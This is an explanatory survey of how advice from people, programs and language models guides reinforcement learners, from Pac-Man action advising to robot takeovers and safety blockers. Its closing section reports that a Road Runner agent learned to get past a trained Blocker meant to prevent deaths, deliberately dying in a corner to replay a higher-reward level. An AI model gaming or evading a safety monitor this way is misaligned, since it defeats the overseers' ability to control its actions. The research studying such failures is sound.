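Torrey and Taylor's advisers were trained agents, not people. They could give 1,000 pieces of advice in Pac-Man, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and 100 in Mountain Car. The Pac-Man learners used either 16 simple features, which allowed an average score of about 2,600 points, or seven carefully designed ones, which allowed about 3,800. The researchers regularly paused training to test each learner without advice or exploration.

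In Pac-Man, when the adviser and learner both used SARSA(λ) and the same features, importance advising produced significantly faster learning than early advising, and mistake correcting did better still. Early advising didn't help the seven-feature learners, which did best when the adviser spread its corrections over about 100 games. The 16-feature learners needed most of their advice in the first ten games. The differences were smaller in Mountain Car, which is easier to learn without advice.

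Predictive advising worked better when its predictions were more accurate. For 16-feature learners advised by a similar agent, 79% accuracy was enough to match mistake correcting. In Mountain Car, where accuracy was between 44% and 59%, predictive advising lost its advantage over importance advising.

The comparison somewhat favours the methods that use importance, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of agents and reported the best, while early advising had nothing to tune. This doesn't explain why mistake correcting beat importance advising, since both had the same tuning.

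Early advising looks better in later work on agents that use deep neural networks. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) calls it a strong baseline because early experience has more influence on what these agents learn. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) treats the timing of advice as a separate policy, which can account for the remaining advice budget.

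The right advice budget also depends on how sure the adviser is. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) found that human advisers with a 10% quota helped an agent significantly more than those with a 5% quota, but only when the advisers' uncertainty was low to moderate. It recommends that unsure advisers give less advice.

### Letting the agent ask

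An adviser who decides when to speak has to watch the agent all the time. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead let the agent ask when it is uncertain. Its neural network has several output "heads", each with its own estimate of every action value. The heads start with different random weights, so they disagree at first and move closer together as the agent gains experience. The uncertainty in a state is the variance across the heads, averaged over the actions:

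μ(s) = (1/|A|) Σ Var[Q₁(s,a), …, Qₕ(s,a)]

Here |A| is the number of actions, h is the number of heads, and the sum runs over the actions. Suppose that in the example state, five heads estimate the value of right as −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and all five output 2 for left and 0 for up and down. The variance is 2 for right and 0 for the other actions, so μ is 0.5. If the threshold is 0.3, the agent asks for advice.

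The designer has to choose the threshold for each task. Da Silva and colleagues used 0.11 in a grid maze and 0.1 in the video game Pong. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the variances by 100, so these numbers don't carry over to tasks with different rewards.

In the maze, the agent could use up to 700 pieces of advice. It learned as well as with importance advising, which used all 700, but stopped asking before it reached the limit. In Pong, it did better than with importance advising and again needed less advice. The Pong result is less certain because it comes from 20 runs and the plotted intervals cover only 60% confidence. The advisers in both tasks were programs.

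An agent can be uncertain about an action's value without being uncertain about which action to take. If the five heads valued left at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 and every other action at 1 or less, μ would be 2, four times as high as before. But left would still have the highest value in every head, so advice probably wouldn't change the agent's action. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about agents that ask a language model for advice. It proposes estimating the value of advice before asking for it, because advice may be unnecessary in an unfamiliar state but useful in a familiar one where the decision is close.

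An agent can also ask fewer questions by remembering earlier answers. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir and Das (2022) trained an agent to model its adviser. The agent asked for advice only when both its own estimates and this model were uncertain, which improved learning in several Atari games.

### When the agent is confident and wrong

If all five heads estimate the value of the action "right" as 1, their disagreement about it is zero and doesn't prompt the agent to ask for advice, even though the true value is 4.5.

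Variance mostly reflects how familiar a state is, not whether the agent is about to make a mistake. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show this with a driving simulator. When the car in front turned suddenly, the agent's uncertainty stayed low and it didn't ask for help before a safety violation. Later it asked for help on a curve it could already handle.

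Their alternative learns from past corrections when to ask:

1. A simulated expert monitors the first two attempts and takes over when the agent's action differs too much from its own.
2. A network learns to score actions. The expert's actions get −1, and agent actions that clearly differ from them get +1.
3. An update similar to Q-learning passes the scores back to earlier states, so a high score can also warn of trouble ahead.
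4. The agent asks for a takeover when its intended action scores higher than about 95% of its actions in the states it has visited on its own. It takes back control once its actions are close to the expert's again.

With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, the trained agent completed 82% of drives, compared with 84% for the expert and 58% and 60% for two methods based on uncertainty. Without the third step, the agent completed only 57%, so looking ahead seems to account for much of the gain. The agent only imitated the expert and received no reward from the task. No people took part, and the method assumes that the expert is always right. It could also miss mistakes unlike any the expert has corrected.

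An agent can also ask for help when it stops learning. Even an agent that confidently keeps going left would eventually ask, because it will stop improving. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025), a simulated robot arm asked for help when its performance dropped or had not improved for a set number of steps, then had to wait before asking again. It learned to pick up a cube every time, using about half as many questions as an arm that asked whenever it could. Without help, the arm succeeded 61% of the time.

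But an agent that asked at random times also reached 100%, with slightly fewer questions. The experiment shows that a little advice was enough, but it doesn't show that the timing mattered. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H think this is because the task was simple, so advice was about equally useful at many moments.

### Sharing the decision

*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) combined the agent's uncertainty with the adviser's knowledge of which states matter, using Pac-Man as the test. When unsure, the agent calls for attention, and the adviser looks at the state and decides whether to use up a piece of advice. Once the adviser has stepped in, it keeps watching until the agent no longer needs help. The adviser was again a trained agent.

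They first compared the two sides separately. After 200 games of training, agents whose adviser corrected mistakes in important states averaged 3,056 points, against 2,688 for the next best method. But the adviser had to assess very many states. The last column of the table shows how long this would take a person at half a second per state, the pace of the Mountain Car experiment with students.

| Who decides when to advise | States the adviser had to assess | Time at half a second each |
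|---|---|---|
| Adviser, correcting important mistakes | 72,382 | 10 hours |
| Both, with the agent calling in states it considers important | 64,711 | 9 hours |
| Agent, asking in unfamiliar states | 6,359 | 53 minutes |

The best shared scheme taught the agent as well as constant watching did, but reduced the number of states by only 11%. It also spread the teaching over 140 games instead of 90. The reduction was much larger, about 92,000 states, when the agent had first practised alone for 300 games instead of 100. An agent with better value estimates is better at recognising important states.

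The agent's rule for calling mattered a great deal. One rule called when the gap between the agent's highest and lowest values was large. Another called when the gap was small, on the assumption that this meant the agent was uncertain, and it did worse than calling at random. In a state with values 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, for example, the small-gap rule makes the agent call, and the adviser declines because the choice hardly matters. This result doesn't count against Da Silva and colleagues' method, which measures disagreement between estimates, not the gap between actions. Amir and colleagues expect importance to be less useful in tasks where the agent can easily undo its mistakes, such as mapping new territory.

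The adviser saved more of the budget when the agent announced its next action. Luijkx and Ajanovic (2025), in *ASkDAgger*, extend this idea to robots that learn to handle objects. The robot presents its plan and how uncertain it is, and the teacher confirms or corrects the plan. A confirmed plan becomes a training example, so the robot learns something even from an unnecessary question. The method adjusts the threshold for asking during training to meet a target, such as a minimum success rate.

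### What each scheme demands of a person

Early advising requires a person's full attention, but only briefly. Importance advising and mistake correcting require it until the budget runs out, even though the person spends most of that time deciding not to give advice. When the agent asks for advice, the person can do other things between requests but is interrupted and has to work out what is going on each time. Reviewing recordings, as Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man volunteers did, avoids both problems, but the advice comes too late to prevent the mistakes in the recording.

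In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off with 18 people who taught a household robot facts about personal objects, such as who owned which mug, while tidying a room. Each person tried all three arrangements and rated how burdensome each was, from 1 (least) to 7 (most).

| Mean rating | Person decides what to teach | Robot asks during the task | Robot asks afterwards |
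|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.09 | 3.01 |
| Keeping track of what the robot still lacks | 4.67 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| Having to reconstruct the situation | 3.94 | 3.56 | 5.33 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 3.20 | 2.28 |

Overall workload hardly changed, but the effort came from different sources. The evidence on interruption is tentative because the difference across the three arrangements was not significant (p = 0.096). Eleven of the 18 participants preferred being asked during the task. Advising an agent in a fast game might be more disruptive than answering questions about a mug.

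The number of questions also doesn't fully measure the burden on the person answering them. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compares language-model agents at equal interruption burden as well as at equal numbers of questions, and includes people's own judgements of the burden. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls with every task they take on. If real advisers behave like this, each question makes later answers less reliable, and an agent should sometimes not ask even when it has questions left in its budget. The paper simulates this fatigue, using assumptions from psychological research.

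Deciding when to ask is harder when several agents share one person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study agents that can search for missing information themselves, ask for it, or work on other parts of the task. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. They prove that scoring each agent separately cannot always give the best order for answering questions, because answering one agent delays the others. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In simulations with three or four tasks, it reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and questions by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

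## How is advice used when the learner is a robot or a language model?

Most of the agents described so far keep a table with a separate value for every action in every state. A robot with cameras can't do this because it almost never sees exactly the same picture twice, and a language model can't because its state is all the text so far. Both use neural networks instead, which produce values or action probabilities even for situations not seen in training.

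People who train robots often advise them by taking over the controls for a few seconds at a time. In many recent systems, though, a program gives the advice, and people only prepare the task or write instructions.

### What a neural network changes

A correction changes only one entry in a table, but in a neural network it adjusts weights that all states share, so the advice also affects similar states. If a person steers a robot arm away from the edge of a slot, the arm will probably also move differently when it starts from nearby positions. The adviser doesn't have to repeat the advice for each position, but mistaken advice spreads just as easily.

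Networks also give values to actions that the agent has never tried, and these values can be badly wrong. Suppose a robot has pushed a plug with forces of 1, 2 and 3 newtons and learned that they are worth 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A network that continues this trend will value a force of 10 newtons at 2, even though a perfect insertion is worth only 1 and that much force would bend the pins. An agent exploring alone would soon try the overvalued action and discover the error, but an advised agent may not, because the adviser keeps choosing other actions.

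Advised actions may be ones the learner would rarely choose itself, which makes them hard to learn from. Off-policy methods, which learn action values, can use an advised action as readily as one the learner chose, but they may misestimate the values of actions the adviser never let the learner try. Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. They assume the learner's own policy chose the action, so the designer has to correct for actions the adviser chose.

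### Mixing two actions

A robot can average its own action with a supervisor's, giving its own a weight of k. *A Learning-based Optimal Market Bidding Strategy for Price-Maker Energy Storage* (2021), which applies this method to electricity trading, credits it to Rosenstein and Barto. In their supervised actor-critic, an actor and a supervisor each propose an action, and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. The supervisor can be a simple controller or a human operator. *A Supervised Goal Directed Algorithm in Economical Choice Behaviour* (2014) explains that the critic learns the value of the actor and supervisor's combined behaviour.

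That matters when the supervisor leaves. In the earlier steering example, the critic learns how well the mixed action of 2.5 degrees right works, but it learns nothing directly about steering 20 degrees left, which is what the robot would do alone. If k rises slowly, the executed action moves towards the actor's proposal in small steps, and the critic can correct its estimates along the way. *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision* (2019) mixes the two actions in a similar way and eventually removes the supervisor's contribution.

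Mixing requires a supervisor to supply an action at every step, which is easy for a controller but tiring for a person. With takeovers, the person acts only when something goes wrong.

### HIL-SERL: takeovers and a replay buffer

The system that later work most often uses for comparison is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. It trains robot arms on tasks such as inserting memory cards and assembling furniture. The robot stores its experience in replay buffers, which are collections of past steps that it can learn from repeatedly. Training works as follows:

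1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images and then supplies the reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. These steps go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises with its own policy while the operator watches. The operator can take over at any step with a 3D mouse, and the robot then executes the human action instead of its own.
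4. The system stores human steps in both the demonstration buffer and a second, general buffer. The robot's own steps go only into the general buffer.
5. Meanwhile, the learner updates its values and policy from batches of stored steps, taking half of each batch from each buffer. It regularly sends the improved policy to the robot.

Drawing equally from the two buffers keeps human actions influential. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the general buffer 40,000, the learner samples each human step about 20 times as often as each of the robot's own.

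The learning method is off-policy, so after a human action, the update adds the reward to the discounted value of the action the robot's own policy would choose next. In principle, the robot learns the value of the human action when the robot itself chooses every action that follows.

When an operator rescues a robot from a mistake, the network can overvalue the mistake. Suppose the robot tilts a memory card too far to recover on its own, and the operator takes over and inserts it every time. The network learns that the operator's action in the tilted state is worth 0.9. The training data doesn't include the result of the robot's own action there, so the network may give that action a similar value. With γ = 0.99, the next update values the tilt at 0.89, although the robot alone would fail. Luo and colleagues warn that repeated long takeovers ending in success cause this overestimation, especially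 early in training. They had the best results when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by lowering the values of robot actions that led to a takeover.

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 separate tasks. Training usually took between 1 and 2.5 hours, although fitting a timing belt took 6. Robots that only imitated people succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average, and took 9.6 seconds per attempt compared with 5.4. On most tasks the imitators had received a similar number of corrections. The researchers also removed parts of the human input on three tasks:

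| Human input | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Takeovers were essential for the dashboard task, where even 200 demonstrations produced no successes. Flipping did not need them, and it is too fast for an operator to correct.

### Learning when nobody takes over

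HIL-SERL learns from what the operator does during a takeover. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, also used the operator's decision to leave the robot alone. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, draws three conclusions:

- While the expert lets the robot drive, its actions are good enough, so their values should be above a threshold.
- When the expert takes over, the robot has reached a bad state, so the values of the actions that led there should be below the threshold.
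- During the takeover, the expert's action should have a higher value than the alternatives.

The robot learns values that satisfy as many of these conditions as possible, then drives again and collects more. If the expert always takes over near the edge of a track and never in the middle, the robot learns both to stay near the middle and to recover from the edge. It doesn't need a separate reward function. In real and simulated driving, robots learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute, not counting the time the expert spent watching.

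The method is meant only to produce driving the expert would tolerate. Spencer and colleagues argue that learning the best action in every situation would require asking the expert about all of them.

Their first assumption fails if people take over late. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They tended to step in after the robot's progress had stalled, so they had already allowed some unproductive moves. Their corrections were also unreliable. The human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, compared with 50% by chance. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, also note that even expert operators make mistakes and can't give the best action in every state. Their method, SiLRI, imitates people more closely in some states than in others.

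### ReF-HIL: learning near human actions

If human corrections are only roughly right, the robot should look for better actions near them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *ReF-HIL* around this idea. A separate network uses successful human experience to learn a reference action for each state. A "human action fence" surrounds the actions people have taken in similar states.

The fence depends on a score that is highest at the human actions and falls off around each one in a bell curve. An action is inside the fence if it scores at least 90% as high as the reference action. If everyone had taken the same action in some state, the fence would lie a little under half of the bell curve's standard deviation away from that action.

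Inside the fence, the robot follows its own learned values and pays no penalty for differing from people. Outside, the system replaces the network's estimate with a lower one:

value = value of the reference action − step cost − (distance from the reference action)²

Suppose the reference action is worth 0.8, the penalty per step is 0.01, and an action outside the fence lies at a distance of 0.5. That action's value is 0.8 − 0.01 − 0.25 = 0.54, even if the network's estimate was 5. Bad extrapolation by the network can therefore never make an untried action look better than the reference action.

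The other half of the method corrects the robot's value estimates directly. The estimate for the reference action must not fall below the value suggested by successful human experience. Up to ten robot actions before each takeover must rank below the reference action, so the robot no longer values a mistake highly because a human rescue followed it.

The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm in five tasks, with 20 demonstrations and human takeovers for each. They compared it with HIL-SERL, SiLRI and HG-DAgger, which imitates human corrections. The table gives the success rate without human help.

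| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| Inserting a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing a cable with two branches | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, depending on the task. This excludes pretraining.

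HIL-SERL's scores are much lower than the 100% it reached in its own experiments. Those experiments used different tasks and a different robot, and HIL-SERL usually needed at least an hour of training per task, so it might have caught up here with more training. Each score also comes from 60 attempts by a trained robot, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Still, the gaps on the last two tasks are too large to be explained by chance in the test attempts.

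Removing the fence reduced success on the cable task by 18 percentage points, and removing the value corrections reduced it by 48. On the gear task, however, the robot did better without the fence, succeeding every time and finishing faster. The gear needed only small adjustments, and the fence probably ruled out some good ones. Penalising the robot for differing from the reference action inside the fence also hurt performance. After about 70 minutes on the cable task, the robot succeeded 45% of the time with the penalty and 90% without it, though this compares only one training run of each.

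### PARTS: practising only the difficult steps

A robot that already has a good general policy may need help with only one or two steps of a task. If it completes each of the first five steps of a six-step task 95% of the time and the sixth 40% of the time, it finishes the whole task in 31% of attempts. Raising the sixth step's success rate to 90% raises the rate for the whole task to 70%.

PARTS, which Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, trains only on such bottlenecks. It keeps the pretrained policy fixed and learns a small correction to that policy's actions. For picking up LEGO bricks, the correction can change only how far the gripper opens, and only within set limits. Because the corrected action stays close to the pretrained policy's, the robot needs accurate value estimates only for a narrow range of actions.

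People watch the pretrained policy fail, identify the bottlenecks, and write a "contract" for each, but they do not correct the robot's actions during practice. The LEGO contract requires the gripper to start open above a brick, and defines success as lifting the brick at least 5 cm and holding it for at least a second. AI coding agents turn the contract into programs that decide when to switch on the correction, whether an attempt succeeded, and how to reset the scene.

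| Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting two earbuds in their case | Full-task success | about 10% | about 40% |
| Sorting ten LEGO bricks | Bricks sorted in time | 54% | 82% |
| Moving a cable between routers | Full-task success | 50% | 95% |

Su and colleagues report that success on the two-armed robot, which did the first two tasks, rose from 32% to 61%. These percentages appear to average earbud success with the share of LEGO bricks sorted. The earbud figures in the table are calculated assuming this, and they match the paper's statement that success quadrupled.

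Practice took 17 minutes for the LEGO task and 29 minutes for the cable task. With the same practice time on the cable task, three methods that did not focus on bottlenecks in this way succeeded in 20% to 70% of attempts. Each result comes from only 20 attempts.

These minutes cover the robot's practice but leave out most of the human work. People also provided a few demonstrations of each bottleneck, checked the success labels for the earbuds and reset the scene when the robot couldn't. Before this, the pretrained policy had learned the LEGO task from 500 human demonstrations totaling 10.7 hours.

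Other recent systems combine human corrections with a fixed policy or automatic help. *Res-HIL* (2026) also adds a learned correction to a fixed policy, but it uses human takeovers as examples for that correction and changes the reward based on when they occur. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses programs to provide much of the help. They hand control back to the robot as it improves, and a person can still override them.

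### Language models as advisers

A language model can also replace the person who suggests actions. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuidedSAC, which uses two models. One uses images and data from the agent's latest attempt to determine whether the agent needs help. The other writes a simple program that calculates a correction at each step. The agent adds this correction to its own action, executes the sum, and stores it in the replay buffer.

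The learner uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method whose policy favours high-value actions much as softmax does. Ma and colleagues chose it because a policy-gradient learner learns nothing from a step on which the adviser completely overrides its action. Such a learner improves by changing its own action probabilities, and on that step these don't affect the adviser's choice. It would therefore stay untrained in the states where it needed the most help. One remedy is to train the learner to imitate the adviser on those steps, as Affinita and colleagues did with their PPO agent.

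Ma and colleagues prove that their method reaches the best policy if the guided behaviour is at least as good as the agent's own in every state. A tabular Q-learner doesn't need this condition, because its updates use the best next action regardless of the adviser's choice. The condition is hard to check, since the advising model would have to detect every state in which its advice does harm.

In Mountain Car with continuous acceleration, unaided SAC learned to stand still to save energy. An agent with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states found the goal after about 80,000 steps. GuidedSAC received help between steps 50,000 and 53,000 and earned high rewards immediately. Starting the help earlier worked better. A moderate duration worked best, because too little help left the guided steps heavily outnumbered in the buffer and too much gave the agent less chance to find better actions itself.

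In a simulated humanoid, unaided SAC learned to hop on one leg, while the guided agent learned to run on two. However, the researchers' instructions to the language model included a hint to start with a regular, wave-like motion in both legs, so part of the improvement came from human advice, given once in the prompt instead of during training.

Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had a language model write a complete advice policy before training, as a list of rules such as "if the key is directly ahead, pick it up". The agent then uses a slightly modified version of epsilon-greedy. It acts at random with probability ε/2, follows the advice with probability ε/2, and otherwise takes its own highest-valued action.

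In the example state, where the agent wrongly prefers left and the advice is to go right, the agent goes right with probability 0.25 + 0.25/4 = 0.31 when ε = 0.5, compared with 0.125 under ordinary epsilon-greedy. When ε falls to 0.05, the probability of going right is only 0.03 unless the agent's own values have changed. The influence of the advice therefore fades as ε falls, without a separate schedule.

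Kadkol and Wong compared two ways to prepare the network before training, using a task in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and fetch a box. The first trained the network on actions from successful runs of the advice policy. The second taught it only how promising each state was, and gave every action in a state the same starting value.

Both kinds of agent were tested with imperfect advice, in which random actions replaced one or two of the policy's eight sub-skills. Agents that had learned from the advised actions did well at first, but their reward fell to almost nothing between 500,000 and 1 million steps. With one faulty sub-skill, their reward had recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7 by 2 million steps. Agents that started with equal values for every action had no such drop. Most reached a reward of about 0.9 within 500,000 steps with one faulty sub-skill, and a high reward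 by about 1 to 1.5 million steps with two. An agent with no advice earned almost nothing.

This probably happened because the first network had learned values for the advised actions but had little information about the others, so new experience disrupted its behaviour before it had learned an alternative. The second network started with no preference between actions and learned one from its own results.

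The faults in this test were fairly mild, since an agent that acts at random in front of a door will eventually open it, while advice to walk into the wall every time would never work. The advice policy could also see the full state of the task, including things outside the agent's view.

People still gave advice in Kadkol and Wong's work, but to the language model instead of the agent. They wrote the task description, watched the resulting policy and explained its failures, although Kadkol and Wong describe the human effort as effectively zero. The simplest task needed no corrections and the longest needed about six.

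### Language models as learners

When a language model is the learner, its actions are tokens, the words or parts of words that it writes one at a time. It calculates a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Guidance in the prompt changes the scores.

Suppose a language model gives three tokens logits of 5, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006. A hint in the prompt raises the second logit from 2 to 6, and the probabilities become 0.268, 0.730 and 0.002. The model is now likely to choose the second token, but it can still choose the others. The hint doesn't change the model's weights, so the original probabilities return when it is removed, and training has to make the model act well without it.

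In *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with models that answer difficult questions by searching the web. The model attempts each question several times and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question, so the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails.

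Their method, ActGuide-RL, uses guidance only when this happens:

1. The model makes a group of attempts without guidance.
2. If at least one succeeds, training continues as usual.
3. If all fail, the system adds the first few steps of a known solution to the prompt, as a plan that the model can consult. It searches for the smallest number of steps that leads to a success.
4. The model trains on the guided and unguided attempts together.

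The last step needs a correction because the guided model chose tokens that the unguided model might rarely choose. The update multiplies each token's contribution by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability without guidance divided by its probability with guidance. For the second token in the example, the ratio starts at 0.047/0.730 = 0.06, so a successful choice of that token counts for only 6% as much as it would without the correction. The model is therefore slowest to learn the tokens it most needs guidance to find. Less guidance keeps the ratio closer to 1, which is one reason to use the smallest amount that works.

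Ji and colleagues tested several small models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, always without guidance at test time.

| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without guidance | 25.2 | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| ActGuide-RL | 35.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 |
| Without searching for the smallest amount | 27.2 | 35.0 | 34.0 |
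| Without keeping guidance as a fallback | 24.3 | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| Without the combined training | 22.3 | 21.8 | 21.0 |

Keeping guidance as a fallback and training on both kinds of attempt mattered most. ActGuide-RL also did about as well overall as training the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. That approach scored slightly higher on GAIA, lower on WebWalkerQA and XBench, and higher on a fourth test, of web searches in Chinese. Guidance helped the larger Qwen3-8B less, adding about 5 points on GAIA.

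No person advises the model during this training. Ji and colleagues suggest recordings of people using computers and phones as a large source of reference actions. For some tasks, the designers first build a correct sequence of actions and then write a question that it answers, so the task already includes the guidance.

Recordings of people would contain irrelevant clicks and detours, so the researchers also inserted irrelevant actions into the guidance. The GAIA score rose from 35.9 to 39.8 when these made up 10% of the guidance, and fell to 29.1 when they made up 20%. The rise is probably chance, which suggests that differences of about 4 points on GAIA mean little. None of the inserted actions were misleading, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would perform with a plan that pointed to the wrong answer.

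## Does advice make exploration safe?

Advice usually makes exploration safer by reducing how often the agent fails while it learns, as it did in Sophie's Kitchen. This is a clear gain when a failure means a ruined cake in a computer game. When a robot works near a staircase or a child, people also need to know whether the worst outcome is possible, and most of the methods described so far do not rule it out.

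### Why a small probability is not enough

Suppose that going down in the example state is fatal. The agent doesn't know this and values down at 0, so softmax at temperature 1 picks it with probability 0.083. To see how the risk builds up, imagine that the agent could return to this state again and again with the same values. (A real agent would not survive its first mistake, and its values would change as it learned.)

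| How the agent chooses | Chance of down per visit | Fatal choice within 100 visits | Fatal choice within 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no advice | 0.083 | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.025 | 92% | over 99.99% |
| Obeying "right" with ψ = 0.8, otherwise softmax | 0.017 | 81% | over 99.99% |
| Softmax with a block that misses 1 attempt in 100 | 0.00083 | 8% | 56% |
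| Policy shaping after three "wrong" labels for down | 0.00025 | 2.4% | 22% |
| Softmax with a block that never misses | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The policy-shaping row assumes C = 0.9 and uses the formula that judges each action separately. Three criticisms lower the probability that down is the best action to 1/(1 + 9³), or 1 in 730. Combining this with the agent's own policy makes the agent more than 300 times less likely to choose down than before, but it would still have about a 22% chance of dying within 1,000 visits. Six criticisms would cut that chance to about 0.03%, and further criticisms would never bring it to zero.

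The source of the labels is also unclear. Evaluative feedback judges an action that the agent has already taken, so the agent would normally have to die three times to receive three "wrong" labels for a fatal action. The adviser could supply these labels safely only by judging recordings, a simulation or actions that the agent has proposed but not yet carried out.

The proof that a tabular Q-learner recovers from bad advice requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which it must not do when an action is fatal. Blocking an action gives up the guarantee of recovery for that action in order to reduce the probability of taking it to zero. The probability is zero only if someone or something recognises the danger every time. In the table, a block that catches 99% of attempts leaves the agent at greater risk than three criticisms do.

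### Blocking actions outside the agent

Abel and colleagues put the block in a program that sits between the agent and its environment. The agent proposes an action, and a person checks it. If the action would be catastrophic, the program blocks it, returns the agent to the same state with a large penalty, and stores the state and action in a table so that it can block the same move automatically next time. Their example is a grid with a goal worth +1 and pits of lava worth −200. An agent that tries to step into the lava receives a penalty of at least 200 but stays on its square. The person can stop watching once every catastrophic action is in the table.

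The program works with any learning method because it changes only what passes between the agent and the environment. The drawback is that the agent can't send the person useful queries, and the person can't fit the advice to what the agent has already learned.

Their rule for choosing which actions to keep also affects safety. If the adviser's value estimates are off by at most δ, the rule removes every action that is more than 4δ worse than the best one. With right worth 4.5 and δ = 1.3, it removes everything worth less than −0.7, including a fatal move worth −200. But this guarantee requires the adviser's estimate for the fatal move to be accurate to within 1.3 as well. If the adviser doesn't know that down is fatal and believes it leads to a harmless corridor worth 2, the estimate is off by 202 and the rule may keep the move.

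Abel and colleagues tested blocking in a game called Catcher, modified so that moving the paddle too fast counted as a catastrophe. A program, rather than a person, enforced the speed limit. After 400,000 actions, the agent without blocking performed almost as well as the agent with it, but its total reward was about five times worse because it had learned the limit by breaking it.

### Training a program to take over the blocking

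A table of forbidden moves is no use to an agent that sees camera images, since the same image hardly ever comes up twice. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, therefore trained a neural network to imitate a person's blocks. They used three Atari games and declared certain events catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Training had three stages:

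1. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked each catastrophic action. The system substituted a safe action and penalised the agent.
2. The network, called the Blocker, learned from these decisions which actions to stop. The researchers set its threshold so that it would sooner stop a safe action than miss a dangerous one.
3. The Blocker took over for the next 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

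Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. The agent could earn more by getting past the Blocker, because dying at the right moment let it repeat the first level, where it earned more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it. The corner looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and deaths rose almost to the level of an unprotected agent. Correcting wrong labels among the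 20,000 training frames took 20 minutes, and retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

Random exploration will eventually find the cases a Blocker gets wrong, and if those cases give high reward, the agent will return to them. A good test score is therefore only limited reassurance. Even if a Blocker caught all of 120 fresh examples, its true miss rate could be as high as 2.5% at the 95% confidence level, and that figure assumes the agent later encounters cases like those in the test.

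### How many hours of watching this takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as the product of three numbers:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

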